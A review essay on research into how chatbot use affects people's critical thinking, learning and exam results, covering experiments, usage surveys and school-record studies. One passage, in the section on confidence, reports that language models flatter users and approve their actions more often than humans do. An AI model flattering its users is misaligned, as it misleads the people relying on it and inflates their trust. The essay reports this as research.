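Zhi and colleagues measured critical thinking directly by asking 393 American adults to imagine being on a city council. A company had polluted the local water and was offering to deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants got seven documents, including a leaked company estimate, a campaign group's pamphlet and a government brochure, and had to write an essay defending a decision. Because all the relevant facts were in the documents, outside knowledge made little difference.

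The researchers randomly assigned people to have either 10 or 30 minutes, and to have a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, citing documents and judging how trustworthy those documents were, and lost points for errors such as made-up facts. Afterward, everyone tried to recall the main idea of each document without help.

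| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

People given 10 minutes wrote better essays if they started with the chatbot than if they got it near the end, but people given 30 minutes did better if they started on their own.

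The evidence that the chatbot did harm is weaker for people who had 30 minutes. Zhi and colleagues had planned to compare the groups in pairs, and no two of the 30-minute groups differed in essay score by more than chance could easily produce. Taken together, the two groups that started with the chatbot differed from the two that started alone by about 1.2 points. By a rough calculation, chance would seldom produce a gap that large, but this comparison wasn't planned.

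The evidence for worse recall is stronger. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than those who never had it. They also scored lower on judging which documents to trust, getting 34 percent right compared with 44 percent. Documents that people hadn't read counted as wrong, so they may have judged less well or just read fewer documents.

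Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the company's offer until they got the chatbot, and then added arguments for accepting the offer. A chatbot can therefore improve people's reasoning by raising objections they hadn't considered, at least once they have read the documents and formed a view.

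The participants also rated their own critical thinking, and these ratings hardly differed between the groups. This is a problem for the surveys, because people whose thinking had changed might not have noticed. People could overlook a gain as easily as a loss, so this doesn't show that the surveys overstated the harm.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested more directly whether people check a chatbot. In three experiments, the chatbot gave people wrong answers to puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

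In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven puzzles alone, and 238 could choose to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They followed it 93 percent of the time when it was right and 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73 percent of the time.

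Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own judgment, with little or no checking. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over a task but stays in control of the reasoning. However, they identified surrender from people's answers, and we can't tell from an answer how someone reached it. A person might have worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, or might have already thought of the same wrong answer.

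The second possibility matters a great deal, because people without AI also got most of the puzzles wrong.

| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

A wrong chatbot therefore lowered scores by about 14 percentage points. Assuming it had no effect on puzzles where people didn't consult it, it lowered scores by about 27 points on puzzles where they did. People followed 80 percent of the wrong answers, but the chatbot probably caused only about a third of those mistakes.

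People with the chatbot also did slightly better overall, scoring about 51 percent, even though it was wrong half the time. Following an AI can be sensible when it is usually right, and Shaw and Nave agree that surrender isn't always irrational. But someone who accepts 80 percent of wrong answers is unlikely to catch a very good system's occasional errors.

Another of their experiments tested whether people fail to catch these errors because they can't or because they don't try. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the group without rewards or feedback. On a puzzle that everyone had to solve alone, 64 percent of the rewarded group were right, compared with 42 percent of the other group.

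Many people could therefore reason better than they normally did, with or without AI. They may also have learned from the feedback that the puzzles were tricky and the chatbot unreliable, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the money. Even with both the money and the feedback, people still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers.

People who trusted AI less were less likely to follow its mistakes, as were those who enjoyed effortful thinking more (a trait called need for cognition). People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were also less likely to follow them, so ability matters as well as effort.

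### Better answers at Bocconi University

A larger experiment found that ChatGPT improved the reasoning in students' work. In OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), more than 1,000 first-year students at Bocconi University in Italy wrote marketing recommendations for the university's merchandise store. Their class period determined whether they had ChatGPT, a training exercise in causal reasoning, both or neither. The exercise taught students to explain why a solution might or might not work, and was unrelated to AI.

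Students with ChatGPT scored almost a point higher on a five-point scale. Their answers contained more ideas, followed a clearer logic and were more like those of experts. The exercise didn't raise scores, but students who did it explained more clearly when their ideas might fail, and as a group they came up with a wider range of ideas. Students who had ChatGPT and also did the exercise got both sets of benefits.

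This account of the experiment comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose economists worked on the experiment with researchers at Bocconi. The experiment also randomly assigned whole class periods, which gives less precise results than assigning the same number of students individually.

The more important limitation is that the results measure how students performed while using ChatGPT. OpenAI reports no later test of the students' reasoning without ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether it made them better or worse at critical thinking. OpenAI says the students weren't simply handing over the assignment, because they still had to choose what to ask and what to use, but a student can make those choices carefully or in a few seconds. OpenAI itself notes that a polished answer is becoming weaker evidence of what a student understands.

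The benefits of the exercise are easier to interpret because the students had to apply what they had learned to a new problem. The benefits also suggest that using ChatGPT doesn't necessarily stop people from applying a reasoning skill they have just learned.

### The MIT brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recorded the brain activity of 54 students and other young adults in the Boston area while they wrote essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third used no tools. The researchers recorded electrical signals from the brain through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). They then calculated how closely the signals from different places were related, which is called connectivity.

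Brain connectivity was weaker among the people using ChatGPT. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review, reports that the difference was in the alpha and beta frequency bands, which it associates with focused attention and complex thought.

An EEG recording shows what a brain is doing during a task, not what it could do during another one, so this result isn't evidence of brain damage. Someone who takes an elevator uses her leg muscles less than someone who climbs the stairs, but her legs haven't necessarily become weaker. Asking for text and editing it is a different activity from composing an essay, so brain activity should differ. Kosmyna told Undark, a science magazine, that the brain areas involved are not a measure of intelligence.

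To look for a lasting effect, the researchers held a final session in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had been writing without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker brain connectivity, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as a sign of "cognitive debt". But only 18 people took part, divided between the two conditions. The former ChatGPT users had also practiced writing these essays unaided less, so their brains may have responded differently because the task was newer to them rather than because using AI had harmed them.

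Stanković and colleagues published a comment calling for a more cautious interpretation of some of the study's findings. They raised concerns about the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and whether others could reproduce them. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* adds that EEG can't necessarily capture something as complex as critical thinking.

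According to Undark, 83 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in the study had trouble quoting from essays they had finished only minutes earlier. This fits the generation effect, which is that people remember words better when they produce them themselves. The finding is evidence about their memory of one essay, and a person could forget an essay's wording but still understand its argument.

### Confidence and understanding

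People who use AI may also misjudge how well they are doing. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77 percent confident in their answers on average but scored about 51 percent. People without it were 65 percent confident and scored about 46 percent. Both groups were overconfident, but the group with AI was more so. In the experiment with rewards, where people rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

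In the first study in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used AI to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people in earlier research who answered the questions without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. The weakest performers on such tests usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. *Cognitive Debt* reports that with AI, people at every skill level overestimated themselves, and that people who knew more about AI were more overconfident.

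The participants were compared with earlier test-takers rather than a randomized control group, so it is hard to say how much of the overconfidence came from AI. They were also judging how well they had done with AI's help, and someone can overestimate that while knowing they couldn't have managed alone.

Research on web search comes closer to showing that people confuse a tool's knowledge with their own. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that people who had searched online for explanations then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated subjects. Nothing they had found in the search justified this greater confidence. In a 2021 paper, Ward found that people who had answered general knowledge questions with Google expected to do better on a later test without it.

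A chatbot could make this confusion worse, because it gives a finished explanation where a search engine gives a list of pages by other people. It may also flatter its users. Riva and colleagues cite research that language models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than humans did, and that people found the more flattering models more trustworthy. But they describe an experiment with 1,500 people in which a flattering model still helped people make more accurate economic decisions when there was an objectively right answer.

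People sometimes judge correctly what they have learned, as Shen and Tamkin's programmers did. But the students in Turkey who used the ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they were learning less, and a student who doesn't notice this has no reason to change how she uses the tool.

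## How most people use AI and how motivated users differ

Many people say that AI has helped them learn, and some explain how. The essay *Don't Outsource Your Thinking to ChatGPT* suggests asking a chatbot for an overview of a topic with a list of sources to read, or giving it an argument and asking for criticism. The essay accepts that language models may well weaken most people's thinking, but reassures readers that they are "not most people."

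That reassurance is a good example of the outlier problem. Someone can be right that AI has taught them a lot and still be a poor guide to what it does for others. The argument has three premises:

1. Where nothing requires tutoring use, it is less common than delegating use.
2. AI's effect on learning depends on which of the two people choose.
3. People who publicly recommend AI for learning are unusually motivated, so they mostly use it as a tutor.

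If all three are true, their recommendations will make AI look better for learning than it is for most users.

### How people use AI when they can choose

In their second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. Sixty-one percent said they had used it to get answers, 27 percent to get hints or clarifications, and 12 percent said they hadn't used it. The chat records broadly match these reports. Of the 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant, 84 percent had sent it no messages.

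Contractor and Reyes found almost the reverse in their experiment at Middlebury. Of the students who used AI, they classified 61 percent as using it only as a tutor, 9 percent as only delegating, and 27 percent as doing both. Of all the students with access to AI, including those who didn't use it, roughly 43 percent used it only as a tutor, and 25 percent had it do at least some of the work.

Other studies fall between these two. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either game theory or Python programming and gave two-thirds of them access to OpenAI's GPT-4o until the exam. They then examined how each of those students had used it on an assignment. In *Not All Students Engage Alike*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 113,255 conversations with a chatbot tutor that ten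 universities and colleges offered in their courses. They labeled 14 percent "deep", meaning long exchanges with many questions aimed at understanding, and 10 percent "shallow", meaning short exchanges with many pasted questions and requests for answers. Most of the rest were brief exchanges about routine coursework or upcoming exams.

In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed 634 Middlebury students about their ordinary coursework. Fowler's *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking* reports on a 2026 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology. Fan cites an Anthropic analysis of 574,740 student conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In about 47 percent of them, the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion.

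The table matches each study's own categories to tutoring and delegating use as closely as possible.

| Source | Setting | Percentages are of | Tutoring | Delegating | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Online fraction problems | People offered AI | 27% | 61% | 12% didn't use it |
| Contractor and Reyes | Supervised essay | AI users | 61% | 9% | 27% did both |
| Yi and colleagues | Game theory assignment | Students offered AI | 49% | 30% | 21% didn't use it |
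| Yi and colleagues | Python assignment | Students offered AI | 39% | 52% | 9% didn't use it |
| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot tutor in college courses | Conversations | 14% | 10% | 76% routine or before exams |
| Contractor and Reyes | Coursework at Middlebury | AI users, averaged over tasks | 61% | 42% | Categories overlap |
| Fowler | American teenagers' schoolwork | Teenagers using AI for schoolwork | 77% | 63% | Categories overlap |
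| Fan, citing Anthropic | Student conversations with Claude | Conversations | Not comparable | 47% | |

Many people delegate at least some of the time when they are free to. Most participants delegated in the fraction experiment and, narrowly, in the Python course, but it isn't generally true that most people do.

The true shares may be higher, because people seem to underreport delegating work to AI. At Middlebury, chat records show that 29 percent of students with access had ChatGPT draft text for them, but only 17 percent said so. An AI-writing detector also flagged 21 percent of the text handed in by students classified as using ChatGPT only as a tutor, compared with 7 percent in the control group.

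The figures from Chen and colleagues are probably biased in the same direction. They chose the institutions and classes that used the tutor most, and they note that students who use a course's own tutor may be keener to learn than those who use a general chatbot. Students who want an essay written for them can easily use ChatGPT instead.

The neuroscientist Vivienne Ming gives a much lower figure for good use. Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?* quotes her *Wall Street Journal* essay on an experiment in which people teamed up with AI to predict real events. In "roughly 5% to 10% of teams", people argued with the AI and demanded evidence, and these teams made the best predictions. The experiment measured how well people made forecasts while they had AI, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many people use AI to learn.

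### Why the majority changes

The fraction experiment and the Middlebury experiment gave people very different reasons to work. In the fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat $3.40, and anyone who copied the answers could finish sooner. At Middlebury, students were told that their main task was to learn about the topic, and they could win money for good test answers. They also put their phones away, and two supervisors watched each room.

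The people were different too. Middlebury admits only about 10 percent of applicants, and students in the experiment averaged 1386 out of 1600 on the SAT, a college admission test. The tasks may matter just as much. A fraction problem has a short answer anyone can copy in seconds, but someone who has to write about an unfamiliar topic like gene editing will naturally start by asking what it is.

Some evidence suggests that the setting matters even among similar students. In the Middlebury survey, which covered ordinary coursework, delegating was fairly common, and students said they did it mainly to save time when they had too much work. The survey measured use differently from the experiment, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues found the least copying and pasting in conversations shortly before exams, when students had the most reason to learn the material.

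People may also delegate more when AI is more reliable. In the study by Yi and colleagues, GPT-4o got nearly all the Python problems right but made mistakes in game theory, and students copied much more often in Python. The two courses had different students and different problems, so this is only suggestive. If the pattern is general, people will have more reason to copy as chatbots improve.

None of these studies varied the stakes, the supervision or the chatbot's accuracy while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell from them which of these would do most to change how people use AI.

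### Does the type of use cause the difference in results?

People who use AI as a tutor generally do better afterward than people who delegate. In the fraction experiment, the gap was large.

| How people used the assistant | People | Easy problems solved beforehand | Final problems solved without AI | Final problems skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
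| For hints or clarifications | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

The people who ignored the assistant scored 12 points above the control group. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a hundred. AI can't have caused it, because nearly all of these people never sent the assistant a message. They were probably better at fractions or more conscientious than the average participant. Selection of this kind could also explain some of the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, so the results don't establish that asking for answers lowers scores by 12 points or that asking for hints is harmless.

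Liu and colleagues point out that the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems beforehand. But there were only three, each with a single step, so they could hardly separate competent people from very good ones, and they couldn't measure how hard someone would work on the fourteenth problem. Liu and colleagues also say that these comparisons don't necessarily show cause and effect.

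The effect of using the assistant can only be estimated. Because the researchers offered AI at random, about 12 percent of the control group would presumably have ignored it too. If those people also averaged 89 percent, the rest of the control group must have averaged about 75 percent. People who used the assistant averaged 68 percent, so under that assumption, using it lowered their scores by about 7 points on average.

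The experiment doesn't show how that loss was divided. If the people who asked for hints would have scored 70 percent without AI, the hints raised their scores by 6 points, and the people who asked for answers lost about 13. If the people who asked for hints would have scored 85 percent, the hints lowered their scores by 9 points, and the people who asked for answers lost only about 6. Both versions fit the published averages. The first seems more likely, since people who asked for hints had done slightly worse than the others on the easy problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

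Having AI write some of the text may do little harm to a student who also asks it to explain things. At Middlebury, students who used ChatGPT both as a tutor and as a writer scored 0.58 SD above the control group right after studying and 0.28 SD above it a week later. Those who used it only as a tutor scored 0.34 and 0.24 SD above. Those who used it only as a writer went from 0.29 SD above the control group to 0.24 SD below, but there were very few of them. They also spent about 15 percent less time on the task than the tutor-only students, so they may have cared less about it from the start.

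In the study by Yi and colleagues, students who tried a problem before asking, checked the AI's answers or corrected its mistakes outscored the control group on the exam, while those who copied or ignored the AI did not. These categories partly select for stronger students, because a student can correct a chatbot's mistake in game theory only if she understands enough game theory to notice it.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who is steered toward using AI as a tutor. In four of the six that Contractor and Reyes found, this steering raised later test scores. In another, students learned about as much from ordinary ChatGPT as from a version designed to guide them. In the last, students who received written advice on using ChatGPT well pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores didn't rise. These experiments support the premise that the type of use matters, but they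 show that better habits don't always lead to more learning.

### What researchers would have to randomize

An experiment that assigns people a kind of help doesn't fully control how they use it. Aysa Fan distinguishes between the kind of help a system is set up to give and the mental work a person does while using it. One student may click through hints without thinking, while another carefully compares a finished answer with her own. Of the studies Fan reviewed, three randomized the kind of help, and none randomized the mental work.

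One of those three suggests that leaving more work to the learner isn't always better. Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. The odds that a student revised her work were about three times as high when the feedback said what to fix as when it only prompted her to reflect. Combining the two worked best. Beginners who got only the reflective prompts often didn't know what to do with them.

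Fan proposes an experiment in which beginners and experienced people all use the same model, but researchers randomly assign each person a version that gives answers, gives hints, comments on the person's own attempt or grades it. The researchers would use the chat records to check how much of the planning, writing and checking each person did. To separate the effect of a person's behavior from that of the tool's design, they could give everyone an identical chatbot and prompt a random half to use it differently. Participants would be tested later, without AI, on problems that include new kinds.

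Such an experiment would still include only a small fraction of the people who use AI. AI companies' records mostly cover skilled people using expertise they already have (the stock), while learning experiments mostly study people still acquiring a skill (its formation). Fan calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap". She suggests linking students' chat records, with their consent, to their own later test results. She tried something similar with existing data on 181 university students, but the sample was too small to compare different types of users. She recommends designing studies to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would take thousands of students.

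### Who uses AI as a tutor

Surveys and records show that some kinds of student use AI more carefully than others, but the differences are often modest. In *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use*, Pan, Glick and Xu (2026) surveyed 6,793 high-school students in the Mexican state of Chihuahua who had used AI. For each subject, they sorted the students into three groups by how good the students thought they were at it and how much they valued it. The students also rated how often they copied answers from AI in math, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always).

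| Group in math | Confidence in own ability | Value placed on math | Students | Copies answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | High | High | 2,207 | 2.18 |
| Aspirational | Low | High | 2,809 | 2.53 |
| Disengaged | Low | Low | 1,777 | 2.69 |

The Disengaged students copied most, but the Aspirational students, who valued math highly, copied nearly as much. The Confident students, who valued math and also thought they were good at it, copied less, and the gap between them and the Aspirational students was larger. Wanting to learn a subject may not be enough to stop a student from copying if she doubts she can do the work. For writing, the Disengaged students used AI the least for most purposes, so low motivation doesn't always mean heavier use. All of this is self-reported, and students who are good at math may copy less because they need less help.

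Chen and colleagues also found that 19 percent of conversations at highly selective universities were deep, compared with 12 percent at other universities, although students at both used the tutor about equally often. Students tended to keep their habits. A student's next conversation was shallow 47 percent of the time after a shallow one, but only 7 percent of the time after a deep one. The records don't include course grades, so the researchers couldn't tell whether deep conversations led to more learning.

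Yi and colleagues tested whether careful use of AI explains why students from better universities did better on the exam. In the game theory course, students one tier higher in a three-tier university ranking were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI actively and critically. But this kind of use accounted for only 14 percent of the link between university ranking and exam scores, and 19 percent of the link between prior knowledge and exam scores. In the Python course, it accounted for about 31 percent of each link, but that result is based on only 54 students with AI.

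Most of the advantage therefore came from something other than how students used AI, despite the paper's title. In every estimate, AI helped well-prepared students more than others, but none of the estimates was statistically significant, so the study did not establish this difference.

How people use AI may also depend on their need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) describes the concern that people high in this trait can use AI as a partner in thinking, while for many others it will replace thinking. The paper gives no data on this, but Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments offer some support, since people high in need for cognition were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. The experiments didn't test whether these people learned more with AI.

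Choudhuri and colleagues measured a similar trait, the need to understand how and why things work. Students whose AI use was one standard deviation higher reported this need about 0.21 standard deviations less strongly. This link is weaker than the ones the study found between AI use and critical thinking or reflection, and the direction of causation is just as unclear.

### Are the people who recommend AI unusual?

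The premise that AI's advocates are unusually motivated has the least evidence behind it. No study seems to have compared people who publicly recommend AI for learning with other users. People who write essays about how to learn with a chatbot plausibly care more about learning than most people do, and they describe habits that take effort, such as reading the sources a chatbot finds. But the conclusion that advocates are more motivated is an inference from a few examples.

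Many advocates may also be unusual because they are experts. A historian who asks a chatbot about a war she has studied for years can tell which parts of its answer are wrong. She might sincerely recommend it to a beginner who can't. According to Fan, none of the AI usage data she reviewed records this difference between users.

People who are enthusiastic about technology are not necessarily enthusiastic about learning. Choudhuri and colleagues found that students who enjoyed technology, felt confident with computers and were comfortable taking risks were more prone to the loss of reflection and critical thinking associated with heavy AI use. These findings rest only on survey answers, but they count against the idea that the keenest AI users are generally the most careful. If so, some enthusiasts may misjudge AI's effects even on themselves.

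Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI judged its effect on their own scores fairly accurately but overestimated its effect on other students. After the second test, the researchers asked all students how much AI had raised their score, or would have raised it. The actual effect was 3.9 percentage points. On average, students with access guessed 3.0 points for themselves and 11.2 for other students. Students without access guessed that AI would have raised their own scores by an average of 25.5 points.

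### The case against the outlier argument

The outlier argument can sound condescending, as if a thoughtful few knew how to use AI and everyone else were fooling themselves. In *My "Are you presuming most people are stupid?" test*, Masley rejects any claim about society that implies most people are incredibly stupid about their own daily lives. He argues that students who have ChatGPT write their essays know they are giving up learning to save time, just as students who google homework answers do.

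Many students say AI can harm their learning, but students don't always notice when it does. In the Common Sense Media survey, 38 percent of teenagers who use AI said that having it available leads them to come up with fewer ideas of their own. About as many felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to finish assignments. At Middlebury, most students who described how AI affects learning named both a way it helps and a way it harms. But in a Turkish study, students who used an ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

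But the outlier argument can hold even if people aren't stupid. A student can know exactly what she is giving up and still copy an answer because the assignment is due in the morning. Even Masley calls cheating with ChatGPT "a gigantic crisis in education". *Don't Outsource Your Thinking to ChatGPT* likewise blames bad incentives, noting that many students attend college more for credentials and contacts than for learning. Delegating can also be sensible. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study had little reason to practice fractions, since they were paid a flat fee.

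A more serious problem is that the argument tends to divide people into two types. Fowler says that the survey of teenagers didn't find one group outsourcing their thinking and another using AI responsibly. Of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 63 percent got answers from it and 77 percent used it for help without getting an answer, so at least 40 percent must have done both. Someone who praises AI as a tutor may also delegate a good deal to it, and may be describing her best sessions rather than her usual ones. Stories about students who cheat on everything can mislead in the same way, because those students may be just as unusual as the enthusiasts.

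## Changes in learning across whole populations since ChatGPT

By studying everyone in a school system, researchers can avoid relying on unusual users, whether enthusiasts or cheats. Since late 2022, most students have chosen their own AI tools and how to use them. Researchers can therefore use school records from these years to study the effects of ordinary use over months or years, which they can't do with short experiments. But no one assigned AI use at random, so researchers need another way to make a fair comparison.

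### Comparing changes rather than scores

Several of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that some students at a school start using a chatbot in January and the others never do. Their average exam scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Autumn exam | Summer exam | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Started using AI in January | 60 | 58 | −2 |
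| Never used AI | 57 | 61 | +4 |

In the summer exam, the AI users score 3 points below the others. That understates their loss, because they used to score 3 points above them. Their own scores fell by only 2 points, but that understates the loss too, because the other students' scores rose by 4, perhaps because the exam was easier. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(58 − 60) − (61 − 57) = −6

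This corrects for lasting differences between the groups, such as AI users being better students, and for anything that affects both groups equally, such as an easy exam. It assumes that without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount, which economists call parallel trends. If many of the AI users had also fallen ill in January, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the illness. Researchers usually check whether the groups' scores moved together before AI arrived. That makes the assumption more plausible, but something else could still have changed at the same time as AI arrived.

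### A very large loss in Chinese schools

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, report by far the largest loss. They followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China, using 30 months of school records between September 2022 and June 2025. In a June 2025 survey, the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80 percent had used it. The researchers compared students who started in a given month with students who never started.

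| Outcome | Time since starting to use AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homework scores | 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months | −30% (from 64 minutes to about 45) |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6–10 months | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam | 2 years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam | 2 years or more | −18% |

The changes in scores are percentages of the average score among students who weren't using AI. If that average was 60 marks, a 20 percent loss is 12 marks.

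This looks much like the 17 percent loss among the GPT Base students in Turkey, but the Turkish students lost 0.19 standard deviations (SD) and the Chinese students lost 1.4 SD, which would take someone from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese figure is for an average over seven to nine subjects. Such averages vary less between students than scores in one subject do, so the same loss amounts to more SDs. But in math alone, the Chinese loss was still 0.84 SD, more than four times the Turkish one.

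Monthly exam scores took about six months to fall by the full amount, and entrance exam scores took about two years. The entrance exams cover several years of material, so a student who had just started using AI had learned most of it without AI. The entrance exam results are less certain because most students take each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use ordinary school exam scores as the baseline.

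Students who reported using AI more had larger losses on the monthly exams. Those who reported up to an hour a week lost 5 percent, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30 percent. The third of students with the best earlier scores lost 24 percent, compared with 16 percent for the weakest third.

Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the harm to students who had AI do their homework. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent took less than that, and they scored high on homework but very low on exams. The others still spent 50 to 65 minutes on homework and did about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time.

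The students who kept up their homework time had average exam scores before they started using AI, so they weren't simply better students. They may still have been more conscientious or had stricter parents. The researchers say the link between homework time and exam scores may not be causal, so making everyone spend longer on homework might not undo the loss.

The time saved also seems too small to explain the loss alone. AI users saved two to three hours a week, about 5 or 6 percent of their total study time, but their exam scores fell by 20 percent. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practice questions teach more per hour than other kinds of study, and that students who had AI do their weekend homework probably had it do other schoolwork too.

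The researchers estimated that 50 percent of students who had used AI for more than five months had fully handed over their homework to it. Only about 80 percent of students had used AI at all, so the share of all students can't have been much above 40 percent. Benjamin Riley's alarmed essay about the study, *the 50 percent problem*, overstates the finding by concluding that the share was about half of all students. Riley has better support for his point that AI users who kept up their homework time had no clear advantage in exams over students without AI.

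### Could something else have lowered the Chinese scores?

The weakest assumption is that nothing else changed when students started using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of parents leaving home to work elsewhere, which is common in parts of China and tends to lower children's results. A child whose parents have just left may also start using a chatbot for homework help. The difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect would then include the effect of the parents' absence.

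Strömberg and colleagues reply that family shocks would also have hurt students who didn't use AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when few students used it. Yet only five students without AI saw their average fall by more than 20 percent of the baseline within six months. Demombynes accepts that family shocks can't explain the whole loss, but thinks they could explain a small part.

The researchers also considered whether teachers had changed their exams in response to AI. This doesn't seem to explain the loss, because AI users lost about 23 percent on exams that were the same across the county's schools. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, lists other limitations: students reported their own AI use, the homework times are based on when students opened and submitted assignments online, and the paper gives little information about the quality of the exams.

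Some features of the data are harder to explain:

- The estimated loss after five months of AI use was largest, at around 25 percent, in early 2023. Those students said they had started in September or October 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November, and China blocked it. They may have misremembered the date or counted some other homework app as AI. It would still be surprising if AI did more harm then than in June 2025, when the estimated loss was 16 percent and chatbots were much better and easier to get.
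- Illness, family trouble and boredom affect schoolwork everywhere, so one would expect far more than five large falls among thousands of students without AI. The reply about family shocks depends on scores being this stable.
- The researchers say that averaging across subjects cuts the spread of scores roughly in half. By a rough calculation, that would happen only if the correlation between a student's scores in different subjects were about 0.15. Students who are good at one subject are usually good at others.
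- About half of the families have a recorded income below 500 yuan (around $70) a month, in a county where economic output per person is nearly $6,000 a year.

All of these may have ordinary explanations, but the size of the loss needs confirmation from another place or from other researchers using the same records. The direction is easier to believe because the Turkish experiment also found a loss.

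### Word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues compared kinds of math problem rather than kinds of student. They analyzed 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online math-learning platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. Other ALEKS problems have students read a graph and move points or lines on the screen, and these were much harder to hand over to AI. If students had become faster for some general reason, such as better lessons, they should have sped up on both kinds of problem.

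After ChatGPT's release, older students spent steadily less time on word problems compared with graph problems.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems, over eleven quarters |
| --- | --- |
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
| Middle school | −9.0% |
| High school | −31.3% |
| College | −26.9% |

This pattern fits AI use, since older students do more of their work unsupervised. Times on graph problems stayed about the same.

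To test whether students had just become quicker at word problems, the researchers looked at a separate ALEKS test, which more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in math courses. Some students take it at home, and others take it under supervision. The time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6 percent relative to graph problems when they were unsupervised, but didn't change when they were supervised. Students who had become quicker should have been quicker in both settings, so this is good evidence that many were using AI at home.

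The proctored tests also measure what students could do without AI. Students usually take the test, practice on the platform, and then retake it. The researchers analyzed only the questions on the second test that the software had chosen at random rather than adapted to the student. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to the odds for graph problems.

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a fall in odds differs from a fall in the percentage of correct answers. If 70 percent of answers were correct before, the odds were 70/30, or 2.33. A 25 percent fall takes them to 1.75, which corresponds to 1.75/2.75, or about 64 percent correct. The loss is about 6 percentage points, or about 0.16 SD on a standard conversion.

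The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions and has a wide margin of error. From a starting point of 70 percent, the new figure could be anywhere from about 57 percent to just under 70 percent.

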